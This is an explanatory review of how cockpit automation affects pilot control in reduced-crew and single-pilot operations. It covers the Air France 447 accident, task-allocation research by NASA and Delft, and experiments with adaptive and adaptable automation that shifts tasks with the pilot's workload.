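To keep effective control, a lone pilot has to understand what the aircraft is doing, have the time and means to intervene, and be able to carry out the intervention. A pilot can lack any one of these while having the others. One may see at once that the aircraft is descending too early but need a minute of typing to stop it. Another may have enough time and a working control stick but not have flown by hand at cruising altitude for years.

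Designers add automation to relieve the pilot, and on most flights it does. But it also gradually weakens the pilot's effective control during these flights, and this is hard to notice because they are uneventful.

### How automation erodes control

Pilots who fly by hand learn about the aircraft's condition from every correction they make. If ice is building up on the wings, for example, they may find that the aircraft needs more and more correction to stay level. When an autopilot makes those corrections, the altitude and speed look normal, and the pilot will notice the change only by looking for it. If the autopilot then reaches its limit and disconnects, the pilot takes over an aircraft already in trouble, without knowing how it got there.

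Reitsma's (2025) Delft doctoral thesis, *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, summarises research on the out-of-the-loop problem. People who only monitor automation tend to be slow and inaccurate, and they find it hardest to take over after a long time without taking part. Workload and situation awareness both tend to fall as the level of automation rises.

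Complacency means relying on a machine for things it cannot reliably do. It usually starts sensibly. A pilot who has checked a system on hundreds of flights without finding an error has good reason to check it less often, because each check takes attention. Telling pilots to be more vigilant does little to change this. In a crew of two, the other pilot may still be checking, but if a lone pilot stops checking, no one else is there to do it.

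Mode confusion can affect even an attentive pilot. Johnson notes in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a report to NASA, that modern autoflight systems may have hundreds of modes, some only subtly different. On a Boeing 747-400, a single button marked VNAV puts the automation in control of the descent. In one mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to keep the aircraft on the planned descent path. In another, it does so to hold a speed, and the aircraft may drift off the path. The computer picks the mode, and a short label at the top of the display (VNAV PTH or VNAV SPD) shows which is active. A pilot who misses the change may wait for the aircraft to meet an altitude restriction that the autopilot is no longer tracking.

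Skill loss develops more slowly. Pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it, and Reitsma says their thinking skills can decline too, because they get less practice at working out what is wrong. A pilot who is less sure of flying by hand then has more reason to leave the autopilot on, which can lead to further skill loss.

Automation can also use up the time it was supposed to save. Setting up a system can take as long as doing the original task, and may be more fiddly.

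### Air France 447

The Air France flight 447 accident over the Atlantic in 2009 shows how quickly a crew can lose its understanding of the aircraft. The Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain left the cockpit at about 2:02 a.m., with two co-pilots at the controls. Six minutes later the crew turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather shown on the radar.

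At 2:10:05 the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a back-up mode called alternate law, which lacks the normal protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The aircraft was in a stall when the captain came back about a minute and a half later, and it stayed in the stall until it hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

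The BEA describes a chain of failures in the cockpit. Inappropriate control inputs upset the flight path. The crew did not connect the lost speed readings with the procedure for that fault. The pilot monitoring noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying did not correct it enough. The crew then missed the signs of an approaching stall and never diagnosed the stall, so they did not take the actions that might have made recovery possible.

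The crew first lost their understanding of the situation, and they never regained it. They had four minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the impact, but they did not know what they had to correct. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, on subjects including pilot training, simulators, cockpit ergonomics and certification, so it clearly did not blame the accident on the three pilots alone.

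Flight 447 is better evidence about handovers than about the out-of-the-loop problem, which writers on automation often use it to illustrate. The BEA's sequence of events is consistent with the out-of-the-loop reading but does not prove it. The crew had changed course two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, so they were hardly ignoring the flight. The autopilot disconnected without warning because its speed data had failed, so the pilots took over with the same bad data and less protection than usual.

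In this case, two pilots were at the controls, one more than under eMCO, and the cross-check between them came too late to help. That is a reason not to overrate the second pilot, but it doesn't suggest that one pilot would have done better. The captain's return is more directly relevant to smaller crews. He had less than three minutes to walk in, diagnose a stall and get the others to act on it, whereas the European A350 trial allowed a returning captain 15 minutes just to wake up.

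### Measuring a division of tasks

From 2006 to 2010, NASA funded a research project at the Georgia Institute of Technology to find ways of comparing different divisions of tasks between pilot and machine before anyone builds the cockpit. The method Johnson describes breaks a flight into functions and the small actions that make them up, assigns each to the pilot or the machine, and simulates the result on a computer.

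Johnson proposes eight measures for assessing how functions are divided between the pilot and the automation. Workload is the number of actions the pilot must perform and the time they take. Coherence is the share of functions that belong wholly to the pilot or wholly to the automation. Authority and responsibility are mismatched when the automation performs a function but the pilot is answerable for the result, and every mismatch creates monitoring work. The other measures cover how often the automation interrupts the pilot, how long it operates outside its limits, how predictable the pilot's work is, whether the division suits the way the pilot is thinking at the time, and how well the flight goes.

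The case study was an arrival at Los Angeles, from 31,000 feet almost down to the runway, lasting about 28 minutes. No human pilots took part. Johnson compared four ways of dividing the work:

- **Highly automated:** controllers send instructions by data link straight into the flight management system, which manages the whole descent. Nobody had put this arrangement into service.
- **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and types them into the flight management system.
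- **Mixed:** the flight management system follows the route across the ground, while the pilot manages the descent through the mode control panel.
- **Mostly manual:** the pilot sets headings, altitudes and speeds on the panel, and the autopilot holds them.

The 360 simulated flights included normal arrivals, late permission to descend, an unexpected route change and an unexpected tailwind. Johnson also varied how far ahead the simulated pilot planned and how many tasks the pilot could handle at once.

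| Average per flight, except the first two rows | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches between authority and responsibility | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coherence | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Pilot actions, with no practical limit on tasks at once | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Interruptions during checklists and briefings | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

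The mixed arrangement created the most work because the pilot had to both operate the panel and monitor the computer. The pilot's actions added up to about 40 minutes of work in a 28-minute arrival, compared with 27 minutes for the highly automated version. Mixing manual and automatic flying can therefore combine the disadvantages of both.

The highly automated arrangement needed fewer actions than the mostly manual one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in total time. Automation had mainly replaced one kind of work with another, and in the two more automated arrangements, most of the pilot's remaining work was monitoring.

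No arrangement worked best in every situation. When permission to descend came late, the more manual versions did better because the pilot could select a steep descent directly on the panel. The more automated versions were over 400 feet off the planned descent path for more than ten minutes on average, compared with about seven for the others. In the tailwind, the more automated versions did better because the computer adjusted its targets continuously, while the pilot did so only now and then. The automation also interrupted checklists and briefings about five times as often in the more manual versions.

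Some of these results follow directly from Johnson's assumptions. The simulated pilot dropped monitoring first when overloaded because Johnson had given most monitoring a low priority. That is plausible, and lone pilots in NASA's simulator also dropped tasks, but a simulation that assumes these priorities cannot confirm them. The mostly manual version has no mismatches only because Johnson treats a certified autopilot as responsible for holding a heading or a speed, although the captain is still legally responsible. The mismatch count makes more sense as a count of the functions the pilot has to keep checking.

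Coherence is the weakest measure in the table. The gap between 67 and 76 percent is two functions out of 21, and Johnson says the score depends on how the modeller groups the functions. Giving all 21 functions to the machine would score 100 percent but leave the pilot with nothing to do. The idea behind coherence is still sound, because a pilot who shares several jobs with the machine has to keep track of which parts of each job are the pilot's.

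### Three tasks handed over, three left behind

In Johnson's highly automated arrangement, the three mismatches are in managing the descent, following the route and handling instructions from controllers. The machine does all three tasks, and the pilot has to check them. The example below uses these tasks with invented timings for ten minutes of descent.

| Task | The pilot does it | The machine does it and the pilot checks |
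|---|---|---|
| Managing the descent | 6 changes of 10 seconds: 60 seconds | 20 checks of altitude and speed, 3 seconds each: 60 seconds |
| Following the route | 4 changes of 15 seconds: 60 seconds | 10 checks of the next waypoint, 4 seconds each: 40 seconds |
| Handling instructions | 5 messages of 12 seconds: 60 seconds | 5 checks of what the computer received, 8 seconds each: 40 seconds |
| Total | 15 actions, 180 seconds | 35 checks, 140 seconds |

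The change saves the pilot 40 seconds, whereas counting only the tasks that moved would suggest a saving of 180 seconds. The pilot also has to turn to these tasks 35 times instead of 15. The table assumes that the pilot checks the descent every 30 seconds; checking every 18 seconds would eliminate the saving.

Suppose the cabin crew call about a sick passenger and the pilot stops checking the descent and the route. This frees up to 100 seconds, and nothing in the cockpit looks different. The pilot is still responsible for all three tasks but is checking only one, and a workload measurement would show this as an improvement.

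Deviation alerts could replace some of the checks, but only for errors the software can recognise. If the computer receives the wrong altitude and follows it exactly, there is no deviation to report.

### Give each task to whoever does it better

The oldest principle for dividing work between people and machines is the Fitts list, which dates from 1951 and is named after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Designers list what humans do better and what machines do better and assign each task accordingly. The approach is appealing because it spares a tired pilot from working out fuel by hand when a computer can do it instantly.

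The list considers tasks one at a time. As machines improve, they outperform pilots on more of these tasks, and the pilot is left with the rest, which are mostly rare, difficult and unconnected. Johnson adds that the list doesn't specify who is responsible for the outcome. Reitsma accepts it as a starting point but not as a guide to the whole design. Reitsma also warns against simply giving a machine the job of the missing second pilot, the pilot monitoring, because the remaining pilot would again have an inconsistent set of tasks.

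### Define the pilot's role first

Another approach is to identify why the aircraft needs a pilot, then give the pilot the tasks that serve that purpose. Most researchers Reitsma cites agree that the pilot should make the final decisions and deal with events that nobody planned for. A pilot choosing a diversion airport, for example, needs to know how a fault affects the landing distance but does not need to operate every switch that isolates the fault.

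However, researchers only partly agree on what the pilot's role should be. Don Harris, a British human-factors researcher, sees the future pilot as someone who plans the flight, talks to controllers and keeps watch. He thinks machines could manage the aircraft's systems. Paul Schutte of NASA puts more emphasis on flying the aircraft and managing the workload, and wants the pilot to take manual control often. Both start from the pilot's role, but they would build quite different cockpits. The principle gives designers a better question than the Fitts list does, but someone still has to decide what the role is, and that decision determines most of the cockpit's design.

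### Keep the pilot deliberately involved

*Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, describes a cockpit design in which the pilot uses the stick and throttle to control both the aircraft and the automation, so there is no separate autopilot panel or keypad for steering. To follow an airway, the pilot flies onto it, selects it and pulls a trigger on the stick. The automation then flies along it. Before the next major turn or change of altitude, the system alerts the pilot, who disconnects the automation, flies the change by hand and then re-engages the automation.

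The design addresses several of the problems described above. The pilot always knows about a major change of course because the pilot has just made it. Regular turns and level-offs give more useful practice than holding a straight line. The stick moves to match what the automation is doing, so the pilot can feel its corrections. The automation also tracks when each change is due, which people are bad at remembering.

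The automation also keeps control until the pilot takes it, unless something fails. On flight 447 the speed readings had failed, so this rule against sudden disconnection might not have applied when pilots most needed it.

Schutte and colleagues compared a simplified version of SAFEdeck with manual flying and with automation typical of a modern airliner. In a simulator, 24 experienced pilots planned and flew four flights of about an hour each. They also had to recognise targets and do sums. The pilots noticed an automation failure sooner with SAFEdeck than with full automation, and they preferred SAFEdeck to both alternatives. Mental demand and effort were lower with SAFEdeck than in manual flying.

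The earlier detection of the failure supports keeping pilots involved. The workload result is less useful, because an airline would want to know how SAFEdeck compares with full automation, and the researchers report no significant difference there. The pilots tested also lacked the instrument qualification that every airline pilot must have. The design cannot completely remove conflicts between tasks for a lone pilot, because a compulsory turn may come due in the middle of an engine fire checklist. If the pilot does nothing, the automation safely follows the planned route, but it also adds an alarm to the emergency, and that alarm takes real effort to silence.

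### Automate whole functions

The opposite approach is to relieve the pilot of a whole function, including monitoring it. In the worked example, this would remove the right-hand column as well as the left. This approach works only if the machine is so dependable that a pilot's checks would add almost nothing.

Managing the aircraft's systems is a good candidate for automation. When a pump or generator fails, pilots mostly follow a checklist, and airlines discourage them from departing from it. Harris, quoted by Reitsma, writes that "there is little that the pilot can do to rectify the situation". Pilots are not engineers, and an earlier experiment found that they were not good at judging whether a recommended procedure was correct. Electronic checklists already sense and complete some items, but the choice of items can seem arbitrary to pilots.

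Reitsma gives the example of an Airbus A380 on which an engine broke apart and damaged many other systems. A crew of five took more than 90 minutes to work through the faults and land. A lone pilot would have been badly overloaded. But when so many systems are damaged at once, a checklist written for a single fault may not be the right one, and a machine would carry it out just as quickly whether or not it was.

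Automating the systems also removes one way for the pilot to learn their state. A pilot who has shut down a hydraulic pump by hand knows that it is off, and may remember this when choosing a runway. Reitsma therefore planned to automate more of the systems work and provide better displays for planning the rest of the flight, so that the pilot would know more about where the aircraft could go, despite knowing less about the pumps.

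### The Delft experiments

Reitsma reviewed checklist items and estimated that a machine could do 39 percent of them. The next step was an automated electronic checklist. Once the pilot starts it, the software carries out a sequence of actions that the pilot would otherwise do one by one. It does not operate the flight controls, and the pilot can review the steps or do them by hand.

In the simulator, pilots with the automated checklist finished faster than those with an ordinary one, by roughly as much as the estimate had predicted. Their choice of airport was neither better nor worse. This is encouraging, since the main fear was that pilots who did less of the work would understand less and decide badly. But pilots in both groups made decisions without fully understanding certain hazards or operating rules.

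A second experiment dealt with that weakness. Pilots currently have to collect the weather, airport notices and the state of the aircraft from different places and combine them mentally. Reitsma's displays show the consequences as areas and routes that are open or closed to the aircraft. If the anti-icing system fails, for example, the aircraft can no longer fly safely through some clouds, and the display marks those areas as closed. The set included a map, a side view, a display of time and speed, and an overview of which aircraft functions still worked.

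Thirty-two airline pilots tried these displays in four scenarios. They made better-informed decisions than with current displays and took a more active part in replanning the flight. One reason was that the new displays drew the areas covered by official warnings of dangerous weather. These warnings often describe an area by its coordinates, and pilots using current displays sometimes put the area in the wrong place on the map and overlooked good options as a result.

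The pilots did not necessarily decide any faster, though, and some relied too much on the colours, avoiding marked airports or areas without fully understanding why the display had marked them. In an emergency, it could matter a great deal whether an airport is marked because it is closed or because its runway is slightly short. The displays only gathered and analysed information, which many designers consider a relatively safe use of automation, but some pilots still became complacent.

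These experiments support automating part of a function more than automating all of it. Reitsma estimates that 61 percent of checklist items would stay with the pilot. The pilot also starts the automatic sequence, may want to review it, and still has to monitor. The results show that a machine can take over a large block of routine actions without making the pilot's main decision worse, at least when the pilot gives the command and can see the steps.

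Reitsma predicts that combining the automated checklist with the new displays would improve decisions without taking more time than now. To avoid over-reliance, however, pilots would have to learn to question the colours and look up the original reports, and Reitsma warns that this extra checking might overload them and use up the time the checklist had saved. The thesis concludes that the two aids could help both a lone pilot and a crew of two, but could never fully replace a highly experienced crew member.

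## Can the cockpit itself shift tasks as the pilot's workload changes?

No single division of tasks worked best throughout Johnson's simulated arrivals, so any division fixed for the whole flight will be wrong for part of it. Adaptive automation would avoid this by shifting tasks as the pilot's workload changes. A lone pilot should benefit most, because no colleague is there to notice the first signs of falling behind.

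Engineers have built systems that shift tasks this way in simulators, but evidence that they help is limited, and most of it does not come from reduced crews. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten years of research for the US Army. Of the 133 articles left after screening, only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the others were reviews, design specifications or essays on what such a system might do. One of the 13 dealt with single-pilot flying. Its researchers used a headset to place checklists and guidance in the pilot's view, but the headset was uncomfortable, and its limits were a particular concern when something unusual happened.

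### Five steps, repeated throughout the flight

An adaptive system estimates the pilot's state and the upcoming tasks, then uses these estimates to determine whether the pilot needs help and how much. If the pilot needs help, the system takes over a task and hands it back once the workload has eased. It repeats this cycle throughout the flight.

Automation can help a pilot without taking over a whole task. In *The Crew Workload Manager*, Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues list four kinds of help: putting tasks in a better order, changing how the cockpit presents information, taking over a less important task, and assisting with part of one. Removing clutter from a display doesn't change the division of tasks, but taking over the radio does.

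Handing tasks back to the pilot matters as much as taking them over, because a system that only added automation would recreate the out-of-the-loop problem. The system could also give work to a pilot who has too little. The A320 captains who asked for extra weather reports to keep themselves occupied might have welcomed this. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the goal as keeping workload neither too high nor too low.

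### What should trigger the help?

The simplest trigger is an event. Before the flight, designers or planners decide that certain events, such as a loss of cabin pressure or an approaching missile, will start certain automatic functions. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, in which the commander sets the rules in advance. In its fastest mode, it can fire without waiting for the operator. The Navy keeps the rules few so that the mission planner can foresee the rules' effects. An event trigger needs no sensors on the pilot, and pilots can learn exactly when to expect it. But it provides the same help whether or not the pilot is struggling.

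The cockpit could also measure the pilot's performance, for example by tracking missed radio calls or drift from the planned altitude. This responds to the individual, but often too late, because the pilot has to do something badly before the system reacts. Good pilots can also keep their performance steady by working harder until they have no spare capacity. During cruise on autopilot, there is hardly any performance to measure.

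A task model adds up the demands of everything the pilot is doing. If it includes the flight plan, it can also add up the demands the pilot will face in five minutes, so the system can step in before the pilot is overloaded. But it doesn't account for differences between pilots, so two pilots with the same tasks get the same score even if one has been awake since three in the morning.

Bodily signals, such as heart rate, eye movements and brain activity, depend on the person and are available continuously, even when the pilot is sitting still and thinking hard. Apart from the practical problems of wearing sensors in a cockpit, the main difficulty is that a single "high workload" reading does not show what kind of work is causing it. A pilot whose eyes are fully occupied may still handle a spoken message easily. If the software responds by taking over the radio, it removes a task the pilot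 could manage and leaves the one causing the overload.

The more ambitious systems combine these triggers. A task model can predict workload, an event trigger can override that prediction in an emergency, and measurements of the pilot can correct it when the pilot is having more difficulty than usual.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose that a system scores the pilot's workload by adding up points for each task (the numbers here are invented). Watching the flight path counts for 20 points, a checklist for 30, a radio exchange for 15 and comparing airports for a diversion for 30. If the software compares the airports, the pilot still has to check the result, which counts for 10 points, so the help lowers the score by 20. The software starts helping when the score rises above 80 and stops when it falls below 50.

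| Minute | What changes | Score | What the software does | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot is watching the flight path and running a checklist | 50 | Nothing | 50 |
| 2 | A controller calls | 65 | Nothing | 65 |
| 4 | The pilot starts comparing airports | 95 | Takes over the comparison | 75 |
| 7 | The radio exchange ends | 60 | Keeps the comparison | 60 |
| 9 | The pilot finishes the checklist | 30 | Hands the comparison back | 50 |

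With a single threshold of 80, the system would start switching the comparison back and forth at minute 4. The score would reach 95, so the software would take over the comparison, which would lower the score to 75. Because 75 is below 80, the software would then return the comparison to the pilot, and the score would rise to 95 again. This cycle would repeat until the controller stopped talking.

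The gap between the two thresholds prevents this only if it is wide enough. Here the gap is 30 points and the help lowers the score by 20. If the software also took over the radio and most of the checklist, it might lower the score by 50, enough to take it from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. So the more a system helps, the wider the gap has to be. A task model can avoid this problem because the software can calculate what the score would be if the pilot took everything back. Bodily signals only show how the pilot is coping with the help already in place.

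With a wide gap, the machine keeps doing tasks for longer. Between minutes 7 and 9 the pilot could have managed the comparison at a score of 80, right on the limit, but the software was still doing it. A designer has to choose between an irritating system that switches often and a slow one that leaves the pilot out of the work.

The workloads of real tasks also don't simply add up. Reading a map while steering by eye is harder than listening to a message while steering, even if reading the map and listening are equally demanding by themselves.

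### An associate for helicopter crews

German researchers Brand and Schulte (2021) have built a system that takes such conflicts into account. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* describes this "associate" for the crew of a military transport helicopter who also command several reconnaissance drones. The drones take up so much of the commander's attention that the pilot flying has to run much of the helicopter without help. The pilot flying faces a problem similar to that of a reduced crew, since the busy commander can't do much checking. However, this is not a test of a reduced crew, because both seats are still filled.

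The software holds a model of every task the crew might have to do, from whole mission phases down to single actions. It infers what each pilot is doing by comparing this model with the pilot's button presses, control movements, speech and gaze. It also compares the pilot's activity with the mission plan, which shows what the pilot ought to be doing.

Each task has eight numbers, two each for the demands it places on seeing, hearing, thinking and responding. Hearing, for instance, has one number for words and one for the direction of sounds. When a pilot does several tasks at once, the software combines their numbers and allows for conflicts between tasks that need the same capacity. The result shows how heavy the workload is and, unlike a heart monitor, where it comes from. The software makes the same calculation for upcoming tasks to find peaks in workload.

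Three things can make the associate act: a planned task that nobody has done on time, a predicted peak in workload, or a sudden event such as a system failure or a threat to a drone. It then goes through the following steps:

- **Check whether the crew is already dealing with the problem.** If so, and they can cope, it leaves them alone.
- **Point the problem out.** If the crew has missed it but could handle it along with everything else, a box appears on the display and the relevant objects light up.
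- **Make the work easier.** If the extra task would be too much, the software offers a solution that the pilot can accept with one button, or raises the level of automation.
- **Take over the task.** The software may do this only if the crew cannot cope and the risk is high. A synthetic voice announces the takeover, and the display keeps a list of the tasks taken.

In one of the trial missions, a heavily loaded helicopter took off from a landing zone as enemy troops approached. The after-take-off checklist was urgent because completing it switches on the defences against missiles and radar. Gaze tracking and the task model indicated that the pilot was fully occupied with taking off and working out the helicopter's position, and two of the three parts of the checklist were still open, so the associate completed them. The pilot rated the support six out of seven but gave only five for how clear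 it was what kind of help the associate was providing.

Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 such interventions with the crews, trained military helicopter pilots flying in a simulator. The pilots felt supported in 84 percent of cases, thought the kind of help suited the situation in 93 percent, and considered the timing right in 78 percent. They said the associate took away too much work in 11 percent and did too little in 14 percent.

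These ratings are good for a prototype, but they are subjective. The paper does not give the number of pilots, and nobody flew the same missions without the associate. Brand and Schulte say that the associate saved the simulated helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment, but an ordinary warning horn might have saved it too. A comparison with simpler alarms would be needed to show how much the workload estimates, the expensive part of the system, contributed.

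### Showing two pilots who is busier

Honeywell's crew workload manager displays each pilot's workload over the past five minutes as low, medium or high. When one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low, a message appears, and the pilots themselves decide whether to move a task between them. The designers hoped that crews would take news of an imbalance better from a neutral display than from a colleague who hints that they can't keep up.

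The original design relied on brain and heart sensors. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) tested the display without the sensors in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback to Drive Adaptive Task Sharing*. They varied the workload by changing the pace of simple computer tasks, and the display showed the level they had set. Six men took part, only one of them a licensed pilot, and each worked with a partner who was secretly a member of the research team.

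With the display, the time that one person was overloaded while the other had spare capacity fell from about 201 to 143 seconds per 15-minute trial. The standardised effect size was 1.5, and values above 0.8 usually count as large. Correct requests to share a task rose from 2.2 to 3.7 per trial, an effect size of 1.9. Task performance did not change. Everyone did the trials without the display first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although three hours of training beforehand should have limited that.

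The display would be of little use during the solo period of eMCO, because the only person who could take over a task is asleep. It might be more useful on a single-pilot flight, because a pilot on the ground cannot see that the captain is flustered and would have more reason to consult it than someone in the next seat.

### The Navy's desktop experiments

Experiments comparing adaptive with fixed automation go back to the early 1990s, when the US Navy wanted to know whether adaptive automation would work in fighters. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects the early results. Most participants were not pilots. They sat at a computer and had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, balance fuel between tanks and spot faults on engine gauges, all at the same time. NASA designed this set of tasks so that people without flying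 experience could take part, and researchers still use it. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a recent version in which the participant also has to take over from a failing autopilot.

When fixed automation monitored the gauges but missed some faults, participants who were supposed to catch the missed faults found about 32 percent of them, compared with over 75 percent when they did the whole job themselves. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots did better, but their rate also fell, from about 70 percent to 55 percent.

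The researchers then tried temporarily returning the task to people. Eighteen non-pilots worked through nine ten-minute blocks. In the fifth block, everyone in one group had to watch the gauges without help, while in a second group only those who had been missing too many faults had to. A third group kept the automation throughout. Before the change, all three groups had caught about 35 percent of the faults the automation missed. In the sixth block, with the automation back on, the first two groups caught about 60 percent and the third about 30 percent.

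The improvement faded over the following blocks, but in another experiment a second manual period restored it. Pilots also improved on the same test after their manual period.

Doubling the number of faults people catch is a large effect and the best result in this field, but it is weaker evidence for adaptive automation than it seems. In the first group, the change did not depend on any measurement of the participants, so a timer could have triggered it. The group in which the change depended on performance improved by about the same amount. With 18 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two methods. Still, the results support varying the division of tasks, and they provide no evidence that the machine has to monitor how the person is doing.

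This is encouraging for a lone pilot in cruise, because the cockpit could return a task every half hour or so without any sensors. That would help with boredom and missed faults, but not when the pilot suddenly has too much to do.

Another of the Navy experiments comes closer to that problem. Twenty-four non-pilots alternated every ten minutes between doing all three jobs and having one automated. Automating one job improved performance on the other two by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain that shrank with practice. When participants took the automated job back, they did it no worse than before. But the schedule was again fixed, and the workload did not rise and fall as it would in an emergency.

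NASA paid for part of this work and later funded studies that did match the automation to workload. Instrument-rated pilots flew a light-aircraft simulator while the researchers recorded their performance, self-ratings, heart rate and eye movements. The researchers found systematic benefits over automation that did not adapt. These studies are more relevant than the desktop tasks because qualified pilots were flying a simulated aircraft. But a light aircraft is much simpler than an airliner designed for two pilots, and the studies did not compare one pilot with a crew.

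### Brain signals and a language model

In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that uses a pilot's brain activity to adjust the advice the pilot receives. Eight licensed pilots used it while preparing a Black Hawk helicopter for flight in virtual reality. Sensors on the forehead measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and software used the readings to classify the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or about right. A small language model then chose how much detail to include in the next instruction and how to present it, as text, speech or a virtual hand pointing at the correct switch. If the pilot was overloaded, the system would show little more than the hand.

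The system adapted the guidance but did not change the division of work, because the pilots did every task themselves. They were doing a preflight check on the ground, with an ordinary checklist available. The study is relevant to reduced crews only because a similar system might one day read out a checklist to a pilot flying alone.

Each pilot completed nine procedures three times: with the checklist alone, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with adaptive guidance. Compared with the checklist alone, adaptive guidance roughly doubled the odds that a pilot's working memory was in the "about right" state. It made no difference to attention. For perception, it did better than the checklist but worse than the random guidance, even though its purpose is to choose the right form.

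The pilots also made about 55 percent more errors with the adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone. Wen and colleagues suspect that the pilots became complacent and followed the prompts with less thought. According to the paper's summary, the system made the pilots faster, but the difference in time was not statistically significant.

The working-memory result needs some caution. The same software adjusted the guidance and measured whether the pilot's state had improved, so the measurement was partly circular. The software produced ten readings a second, which can make results look statistically strong even with only eight pilots, and some sessions from two of them were unusable. The error count, an independent measure, rose, so a pilot can evidently set the wrong switch even in a state the software classifies as ideal.

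The system might work better for novices. The two Black Hawk pilots interviewed thought it was most promising for training and said experienced crews would not want it in routine flying.

### When the estimate is wrong

Adaptive automation depends on an estimate of the pilot's workload that nobody in the cockpit can check directly. Dorneich and colleagues report classifying workload correctly more than 90 percent of the time in earlier work with brain and heart sensors. At 90 percent accuracy, a system that took one reading a minute during a two-hour solo period would get 12 readings wrong. Averaging several readings would remove many of the errors, but the system would react more slowly when the pilot was in trouble.

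In the *AdaptiveCoPilot* trial, Wen and colleagues found that the language model consistently confused attention with perception and had difficulty choosing suitable guidance for either. These problems arose after the measurement, so even a perfect brain sensor would not have fixed them.

*Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions* (Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from student pilots on training flights in real aircraft. Their heart rate jumped briefly during demanding phases, while their skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity climbed steadily across flights. The students also reported more exhaustion afterwards. Heart rate might therefore suit a system that has to react to a sudden problem, and the skin measures might suit one that tracks fatigue. But if a system used a skin measure with a fixed threshold, the slow climb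 could eventually trigger its help even when the pilot had little to do. The study did not test automation that responded to these signals.

In an earlier experiment that Vogl and colleagues review, researchers used brain signals in real flight conditions to predict when a pilot was about to miss an audible alarm. This is narrower than estimating how busy the pilot is, but probably more useful, because there is an obvious remedy, which is to show the alarm as well as sound it.

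The harm from an error depends on how the system responds. If the Bundeswehr associate wrongly classifies a task as forgotten, it usually just displays a message. The pilot may have postponed the task, as good pilots do when they are busy, and can ignore the message. Taking over a task on a wrong estimate is worse, because the pilot may be halfway through it. Starting with the mildest help is therefore sensible, although even a message gives an overloaded pilot more to read.

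Mistakes in measuring workload may be more dangerous when the reading is low than when it is high. A calm pilot, a bored one and a sleeping one can all appear to have a low workload. A system that hands back tasks whenever the reading drops could therefore give control of the flight path to a sleeping pilot. It should at least wait for the pilot to accept the task, as a human colleague would.

### Surprise and the cost of switching

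Even a correct decision can confuse the pilot. In 22 percent of the Bundeswehr interventions, the pilots did not clearly understand what kind of help they were getting, even though the system announced takeovers by voice and showed a list on the display, and the crews had trained on it. Brand and Schulte suggest announcing changes in advance. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich still lists how to teach pilots about a changing division of tasks as an open research question.

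With fixed automation, pilots at least learn which tasks are theirs, such as running the checklist. If the software sometimes runs it, the pilot has to find out each time and may leave it undone, believing the machine has taken over. Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals for when and why control is shifting. Participants in the Navy experiments saw an on-screen warning before some of the changes, so their smooth returns to manual work may not carry over to a system that acts without notice.

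Switching can also add work. In one Navy experiment, the joystick task went back and forth between person and machine three to ten times in 20 minutes, and performance fell as the number of switches rose. The analysis was preliminary, and in half the sessions the participants chose when to switch, so people who were struggling may have asked for help more often. But the result is consistent with the worked example, in which a badly set threshold would have repeatedly handed over the same task.

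Sharing a task with automation can create more work than handing over all of it. When the Navy researchers had the software handle some of the gauge faults and left the rest to the participant, the participant's workload went up. Participants had previously pressed a button when they saw a fault, but now they also had to work out whether the fault was theirs to handle. Simple tasks like this are better given entirely to either the person or the software. Choosing a diversion airport is different, because the pilot has to be able to judge the software's answer.

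Resuming a task also takes effort. In the worked example, the pilot gets the airport comparison back at minute 9 with a score of 50. That score leaves out the work of finding out which airports the software rejected and why. A more accurate model would add points for this work, and it would then be best to return the task later, or perhaps to let the software finish it.

*Always in (partner) action* points out that most adaptive systems track the state of only one operator, and argues that the presence of a second should affect who gets which task. This matters under eMCO when the resting pilot returns to the cockpit. A system that only counted the pilots present would treat capacity as doubled and start handing tasks back to the crew. But a pilot who has just woken may not be fit to take them, and the pilot who had been flying alone would end up with them instead.

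## Is it better if the pilot decides when tasks change hands?

With adaptable automation, the pilot decides when a task changes hands, so they can consider things the software does not measure, such as how sleepy a returning colleague looks. The pilot also knows about every change because they made it.

The few experiments that compare the two approaches find little difference in how well people do the job. Their results slightly favour letting the person decide, but none took place in an aircraft.

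### Calling a play

A cockpit playbook works like one in team sports, where a captain can call a prepared play with one word because everyone already knows their part. Each play is a plan for one type of event, such as a medical emergency, broken down into steps. The pilot calls the play, chooses which steps the software will do, and can change this later. For a sick passenger, the pilot might talk to the doctor and have the software search for an airport. Without the play, the pilot would have to think of each step and hand it over separately.

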